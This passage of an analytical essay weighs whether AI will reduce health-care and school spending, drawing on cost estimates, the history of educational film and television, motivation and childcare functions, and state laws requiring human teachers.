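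LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* that the companies that make billing tools blame the billing system. They have a point, because a hospital with a fixed yearly budget earns nothing extra from a longer note, so the same scribe could only save it time. The health economist Hannah Neprash suggests in an interview with NIHCM, a health research foundation, that scribes might also lower American spending by keeping burnt-out doctors from quitting. But she thinks the billing features could outweigh those savings.

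### Free advice for patients

The forecasts by Gates and Khosla are mostly about AI that advises patients directly. People already consult chatbots about their health, but there is little evidence on whether this makes them see doctors more or less often, and it could do either. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about minor symptoms, and 200 of them would otherwise have seen a doctor. If the chatbot reassures half of those 200, it prevents 100 visits. If it also tells 10% of the other 800 to see a doctor, it causes 80 new visits, so there are 20 fewer visits overall. If it tells 15% of them to go, it causes 120 new visits, and there are 20 more overall.

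Some of the new visits would catch a serious disease early, so more visits would not necessarily be bad. But a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to make its chatbot cautious, and cautious advice sends more people to the doctor. Doctors' working hours limited telemedicine after 2020. A chatbot has no such limit, so demand for its advice and for the tests it recommends could grow far more.

### Could AI lower total health spending?

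In 2023 Sahni and colleagues estimated that existing AI could reduce American health spending by 5% to 10% within five years. The Peking University economist Gordon Liu repeats the estimate in a speech, *Can AI reduce the price of healthcare* (Liu, 2025). The savings would come from running hospitals more efficiently, helping doctors with diagnosis and continuing care, and processing insurance claims faster. Like RAND's estimate for electronic records, this is an estimate of the savings possible if providers use the technology well.

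Liu's own argument starts from Baumol's cost disease: a consultation still takes a doctor about as long as it did before 2000. Liu thinks AI could change this by making information cheaper, because so much of medicine consists of making decisions with poor information. Doctors can't be sure what is wrong or whether a treatment will work for a particular patient, and patients know even less. Liu also expects adoption to speed up after a slow start, as it did with electric lighting, which took 40 to 50 years to reach every home.

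Liu's price figures suggest that the cost disease is only part of the problem. Between 2000 and 2020, average American wages rose by a little over 80%, but hospital prices rose by more than 200%. If hospital care had needed the same labour throughout, and hospital pay had risen as fast as other wages, its labour cost would have risen by only about 80%. Hospitals must also have used more staff or equipment, raised pay faster than other employers, or increased their profit margins. AI that saves doctors' time would not necessarily change any of these.

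Better medicine can also cost more. Hillestad and colleagues calculated what would happen if electronic reminders led every eligible American to have the recommended screening for bowel cancer. Screening would cost between $1.7 billion and $7.2 billion a year, save at most $1.8 billion in treatment, and prevent 17,000 to 38,000 deaths. The screening would be worth the money, but total spending would probably rise. AI that finds more disease could raise spending in the same way.

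The five-year forecast by Sahni and colleagues runs to around 2028, and there is no sign yet that American health spending is falling. Even if the full saving arrived, cost growth of 9% a year, the rate PwC expects for employers' insurance, would bring spending back to its earlier level in seven to fifteen months. As with the school that moved to larger classes, spending would still be lower than without the saving.

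### How medicine differs from teaching

Most patients in rich countries don't pay the full price of their care because an insurer or the government covers some or all of it, so they have little reason to choose a cheap AI consultation over an expensive human one. Hospitals that charge a fee for each service also lose income when AI makes treatment unnecessary. By contrast, a public school isn't paid by the lesson, so it could in principle keep any money it saved.

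Licences and liability also protect doctors' jobs more firmly than rules about class size protect teachers'. European guidelines call for two people to read each screening mammogram, and Hovda and colleagues interpret European law as requiring human oversight of medical decisions by AI. Brady (2026) writes in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that even AI scribes can lead to lawsuits, because their mistakes are hard to notice. If a doctor must still check everything the AI does, the service can't cost less than the doctor's time.

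In another respect, people should be easier to replace with AI in medicine than in teaching. Patients mostly want to get better, and many would gladly skip the consultation if a pill or a program could cure them. A woman who has a mammogram usually doesn't meet the radiologists who read it, so she loses no personal contact if software replaces one of them. Pupils, however, have to do the learning themselves, and many need an adult to keep them at it.

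That advantage is smaller for long-term illnesses, which account for over three-quarters of American health spending. Hillestad and colleagues assumed that patients take their medicines as prescribed about half the time and follow lifestyle advice only about 10% of the time. Patients might not follow even excellent advice about diabetes from a free AI doctor, just as some pupils rarely used Khanmigo.

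## Why did cheap delivery not make education cheap, and do the reasons apply to AI?

If motivation was always the scarce part of education, cheaper explanations would not have saved much money. Historians, economists and teachers have also blamed education's continued expense on the jobs schools do besides teaching, teachers' habits, politics, and the ways schools spend what they save. AI could avoid some of these obstacles more easily than others.

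### Motivation

Yglesias also uses his comparison of teachers to personal trainers to explain why enthusiasts keep expecting teachers to become unnecessary. The strongest people at a gym mostly train alone, so anyone who studied only them would conclude that videos and forums had replaced trainers. Judging online courses by the people who finish them is the same mistake. Yglesias thinks the typical student wants the degree but doesn't much like studying, and he cites the bad effects of remote schooling during the pandemic.

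Pupils' use of software fits this account. Stanford's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) describes a study of about 200,000 American pupils who practised on Khan Academy for an average of six hours a year. The Argument puts the gain from typical use at 0.03 standard deviations.

But low use is partly due to schools and software. Holt's article for Education Next cites a Harvard study of the program DreamBox, which found that pupils' use depended more on their teachers and schools than on their own preferences. Another program counted watching a video about a mistake as a hint and deducted points for it, and few pupils watched.

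An AI tutor that starts the conversation and notices when a pupil is stuck might do better, although Khanmigo gained little when it began opening automatically. Justin Reich of MIT, who studied the decline of MOOCs, said on the Ryan Institute on Complexity's podcast *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All (with Justin Reich)* (2026) that software has long had buttons for extra help, but the pupils who most need them are not the ones who press them. Vernon points out in *The Inconvenient Lack of Demand for Higher Quality Education* that AI will also produce perfectly customised entertainment, so schoolwork may still seem dull by comparison.

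The need to motivate pupils is a good reason to keep adults in schools, but a weaker reason to keep as many of them. Mexico's Telesecundarias show that the person who gets pupils to work doesn't have to be an expert in every subject.

### Childcare and certificates

Everett Reimer, a critic of schooling, argued in 1971 that schools had four functions. Authentic Inquiry Maths' *What Schools Do* (2012) lists them as looking after children, sorting people into social roles, indoctrination and education. Television could help with the last two, but young children would still need an adult to look after them during the day.

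Summer employment figures show the value of the childcare. *The Summer Drop in Female Employment* (Price and Wasserman, 2023) found that the share of American women in work falls by 1.1 percentage points between May and July, with the drop concentrated among mothers of young school-age children. Schools close at different times in different states, and a Federal Reserve note (2023) shows that women's employment falls when the schools in their own state close, which a general summer slowdown would not explain.

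AI can't look after children, but supervision costs much less than schooling. At the salaries assumed earlier, an aide for 25 children costs $1,600 per child per year, and a teacher costs $4,000. A school that needed an adult only for supervision could hire an aide instead of a teacher and save $2,400 per pupil, or about 14% of its budget, before paying for software. Adult students need no childcare, which helps explain why Georgia Tech could make its online degree so cheap.

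Certification is different, because AI has made it harder. ACCA, a global accountancy body, moved nearly all its exams back to supervised centres in March 2026. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* mentions only security concerns, but Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* reports that ACCA's chief executive blamed cheating methods that use AI. Many schoolteachers now have students write essays in class for the same reason, which leaves less time for teaching. The podcast's host described teachers in Chicago who pay for software that replays a student's edits to a document. Some students respond by typing out a chatbot's essay at a believable speed.

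Examining students costs little compared with teaching them for years. If employers trusted exam results from people who had studied alone, certification would do little to keep education expensive. But employers may also want evidence that someone turned up and worked for three years, which an exam can't provide.

### What fits into a teacher's day

In *Teachers and Machines*, Larry Cuban (1986), a Stanford historian and former teacher and school superintendent, explained the failures from the teacher's side. He wrote that television was "hurled at teachers" by people who did not teach. Teachers did change their methods when a device made them better at something they had already chosen to do. They could adapt their use of a textbook or chalkboard to an unpredictable class, but a broadcast started at a fixed time whether the class was ready or not.

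Records of film use support Cuban. *Critical Perspectives on the Evolution of Technology in American Public Schools* (Gormly, 1996) cites a 1954 study in which Georgia teachers used about one film a month and 32% never used any. In New Haven, 14% of teachers placed two-thirds of the film orders. *Technology and Its Continual Rise and Fall* (Trotter, 1999) describes devices that did catch on, such as the mimeograph, which copied worksheets, and the overhead projector. Television became more useful once video recorders let teachers decide when to play it.

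Reich made a similar argument about the internet in *Failure to Disrupt* (2020). Teachers first use a new tool to do what they were already doing, so the same notes move from the chalkboard to the whiteboard to the projector. New methods take time and coaching, which richer schools can more easily provide. Emma Brunskill, who worked on the Khan Academy study and sits on one of Khan Academy's advisory boards, told Stanford that a class is harder to manage when every pupil is at a different level than when all of them are doing the same worksheet.

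Horn thought Reich's book went too far (*Effort to Debunk Education Technology Falters by Overstating Its Own Case*). But six years later Horn accepted that classrooms still looked familiar (*Despite Rapid AI Adoption, 'Rip Van Winkle' Would Still Recognize the Classroom*, 2026). Mishra likewise found that most uses of AI in schools were conventional (*What a Guide to AI in Schools Reveals (and What It Can't)*, 2026).

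One part of this problem does not apply to AI, because reluctant teachers can't keep it out the way they could keep out television. Reich and Jesse Dukes, writing in Kappan, call AI an "arrival technology" because it entered schools without anyone deciding to buy it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in 60 days. A teacher in Oregon returned from a two-year break to find every pupil searching with Bing, and eventually worked out that Bing gave them free access to GPT-4.

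However, quick adoption doesn't imply savings. Pupils started using AI largely to do their homework, and teachers use it for jobs such as preparing lessons. A school has less reason to change its class sizes if a tool fits easily into a class of 25 with one teacher.

### Budgets, laws and jobs

Schools usually add technology as an extra because cutting jobs to pay for it upsets teachers and parents, whereas buying it with a grant upsets hardly anyone. The United States has about 3.5 million teachers, roughly one in every hundred people, and about 14,000 school boards, nearly all elected. Trotter writes that schools quietly dropped television when the grants ran out.

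Some states now protect teaching jobs from AI by law:

- In 2024 California's legislature voted unanimously that a qualified person must be the instructor of record for every community college course, according to Inside Higher Ed.
- Illinois followed in 2025 with Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201*. The AAUP, an association of American professors, explains that AI may support a community college teacher but may not be the sole source of instruction.
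- From 2027, everyone whom California's public schools employ or contract to teach must be a "natural" person, according to Banchariya (2026), in *California passes law*.
- Post-Journal's *Bans on robot teachers introduced* (2026) reports that New York senators proposed a ban after one school district planned to use a humanoid robot in science and technology classes.
- A New Jersey bill would also require public school employees to be human, according to News 12 New Jersey's *NJ bill would prohibit AI from replacing teachers in public school classrooms* (2026).

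Legislators are acting before many schools or colleges have tried to replace teachers with AI. CalMatters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026) found few such attempts at California State University, where a union was backing a similar bill. Some teachers want to go further, and CalMatters' *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026) calls for a moratorium until teachers are trained and pupils' privacy is better protected.

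Laws that require a human teacher rule out a school without teachers, but they don't by themselves stop a school from giving each teacher more pupils. Job protection also does less to prevent staff cuts in the long run than in the short run, because a district can choose not to replace teachers who leave. If 8% of its teachers left each year and it hired nobody, it would have a quarter fewer teachers in less than four years. Since districts have had decades to do this, their main obstacle was probably that parents and voters like small classes.

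Parents may not want radical change either. Vernon notes that almost three-quarters of American parents are satisfied with their oldest child's education. Vernon also describes a rural district where personalised software was working well until teachers, parents and pupils revolted against it. The story is second-hand, but it fits the satisfaction figures.

AI has no obvious way around this obstacle. Television was such a poor replacement for a teacher that nobody needed a law against using it as one. Teachers have more reason to organise against AI as it improves.

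### Where the savings go

Sometimes technology saved money and the institution spent it. Rocketship's charter schools put the savings from their computer labs into salaries and extra help, while Georgia Tech and Mexico's Telesecundarias used cheap teaching to reach more students. Staff and students benefited, so these cases are failures only if the forecast was that spending would fall.

Reich's worst case is that schools pay twice, first for the technology and then for people to manage it. On the Ryan Institute on Complexity podcast, he imagined a district that pays for laptops, software and technicians, then finds that pupils should write their essays on paper because of AI and leaves the equipment in a closet.

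AI could be different if it saves enough money. A school can easily spend a 1% saving on its other needs, but a 30% saving would be more than $5,000 per American pupil, and voters would probably want some of it back.

### The case that AI is different

The business school IMD's *AI* (2024) suggests that generative AI could significantly reduce the cost of higher education because, unlike educational television and MOOCs, it can be engaging and customised. The difference is clearer if one lists what a teacher does:

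| Part of the job | Television | Older teaching software | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a topic | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Choose the next exercise for each pupil | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answer a pupil's own question | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Mark an essay and comment on it | No | Hardly | Yes, with some mistakes |
| Plan lessons and write to parents | No | No | Yes |
| Get a reluctant pupil to start | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely so far |
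| Keep 25 children safe and in order | No | No | No |

Television could take over only one of these seven tasks, so the school still needed a teacher for the other six. If a school can't cut a post until machines do most of the job, television's failure is weak evidence that a tool that does five of the tasks will fail too. The best argument against treating AI as another television is therefore that savings may come suddenly, as in Patel's speculation about the last 1% of a job.

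Unlike a physics lesson filmed in 1957, an AI tutor can also improve after a school has bought it. A school with a subscription can get a better model each year without writing a new course.

The best answer to this argument is that AI has made the least progress on the parts of the job that require an adult in the room (the last two rows of the table).

### The case that AI is more of the same

People also said that earlier technologies were different from those that came before them. In 1924 Sidney Pressey of Ohio State University invented a machine that presented multiple-choice questions and responded to the pupil's answers. According to Holt, it failed commercially. In 1986 America's state governors, in a report Gormly quotes, expected computers to provide "coaching and tutoring of students through artificial intelligence capabilities" and let schools try new ways of staffing. Even Cuban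 told Trotter in 1999 that digital technology was "clearly more powerful, because of its interactive capacity" than film, radio or television.

*Will AI transform education?* concludes that anyone forecasting a transformation should first explain why AI is fundamentally different from earlier technologies. Second Breakfast's *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too* adds that Sal Khan forecast a revolution in personalised learning before he forecast one in AI. Reich answers people who dismiss the web as a weak precedent by pointing out that it gave nearly every teenager in rich countries a phone connected to most of the world's information, and schools are now banning those phones.

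These examples show that enthusiasm is poor evidence, but they don't show that the technologies are equally capable. Today's computers can hold a conversation about algebra, which the governors' computers could not. If the 1986 promise failed partly because the software didn't work, that reason no longer applies. The web is harder to dismiss as a precedent, because it did work and schools still needed as many teachers as before.

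### How much can a few failures prove?

Suppose that film, radio, television, teaching software and online courses all failed to lower total spending. A simple formula for estimating the chance that the next attempt succeeds, known as Laplace's rule of succession, is:

chance of success = (past successes + 1) / (past attempts + 2)

After five attempts with no successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a one in seven chance of success. The rule assumes that every possible success rate was equally likely before the first attempt. It also treats the attempts as independent, but most of them took place in the same kind of school, with the same budgets and the same need for childcare. If they amount to only one independent test, the chance rises to one in three. The count of failures is a reason to expect that AI won't bring large savings, but not to be very confident of it.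 Whether the causes of those failures still exist matters more than the count.

People also distort old forecasts when they retell them, because failed forecasts make good stories. Wired reported Thrun's prediction that ten universities would remain in 50 years. On the podcast, Reich remembered it as 50 universities in ten years, which turned a forecast that runs until 2062 into one that has already failed. Gormly writes that Edison expected films to replace "books and teachers", but the quotation that follows mentions only books.

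Sceptics forget their own mistakes too, though Cuban is an exception. In 1986 Cuban predicted that computers would seldom take up more than 10% of teaching time in elementary schools, and never more than 5% in secondary schools. In *The dubious promise of educational technologies* (Cuban and Jandrić, 2015), Cuban admitted that this was wrong and guessed that over 30% of teachers were by then using computers or similar devices in lessons at least once a week. Cuban had been right that teachers would mostly use them in traditional ways. Cuban also made a new forecast, that well over 90% of American schools would still be physical buildings with classes grouped by age in about 2040.

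Lists of failed technologies usually leave out those that succeeded without attracting much attention, such as cheap textbooks, copying machines and video recorders. Including them would make teaching technologies look more useful, but there is little sign that any of them lowered school spending. Cuban describes teaching a whole class at once as an innovation that did save teachers' time. It became common in the nineteenth century and was a way of organising pupils rather than a machine.

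Schools might also change because students leave. Vernon suggests that employers could use chatbots to teach their staff for an hour per shift, and that able pupils could move on to college or work before they are 18. Finishing a 13-year education one year early would reduce its total cost by about 8%, even if each year cost as much as before. But an AI alternative has to compete with public schools, which are free to parents, and somebody still has to be at home with the child. Universities that charge high fees are at greater risk of losing students.

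### What each side should expect to see

| What to watch | If AI is more of the same | If AI is different |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils per teacher in American schools | Stays near 15 or falls | Rises, to about 20 if a quarter of posts go |
| Pupils who are behind | Use AI tutors little unless an adult insists | Use them for hours a week with little prompting |
| Money for school AI | Comes from grants and extra funds | Comes from posts that schools leave unfilled |
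| Private tutoring and staff training | Human teaching keeps most of its market | Customers switch to AI and prices fall sharply |
| Spending per pupil | Grows at least as fast as wages | Grows more slowly than wages, then may fall |

Twenty pupils per teacher would return American schools to their 1975 ratio. When the number of children falls, the ratio can be misleading for a few years, because schools have fewer pupils per teacher until they cut teaching posts.

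In an article that Stuff republished, Reich expected that good evidence on how to use AI in schools would take a decade or more to gather. He likes a remark by Ken Koedinger, who studies educational technology at Carnegie Mellon University, that 25 years of small improvements look like a sudden leap from a distance. A flat ratio in 2030 would therefore be only weak evidence against the optimists.

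Private tutoring should show sooner than schools whether AI can replace many teachers, because parents pay for it themselves, the law usually doesn't specify who must provide it, and the tutor doesn't have to look after a class. If most families who can afford a human tutor still pay for one in 2030, when a very capable AI tutor costs almost nothing, schools are unlikely to manage with many fewer teachers.
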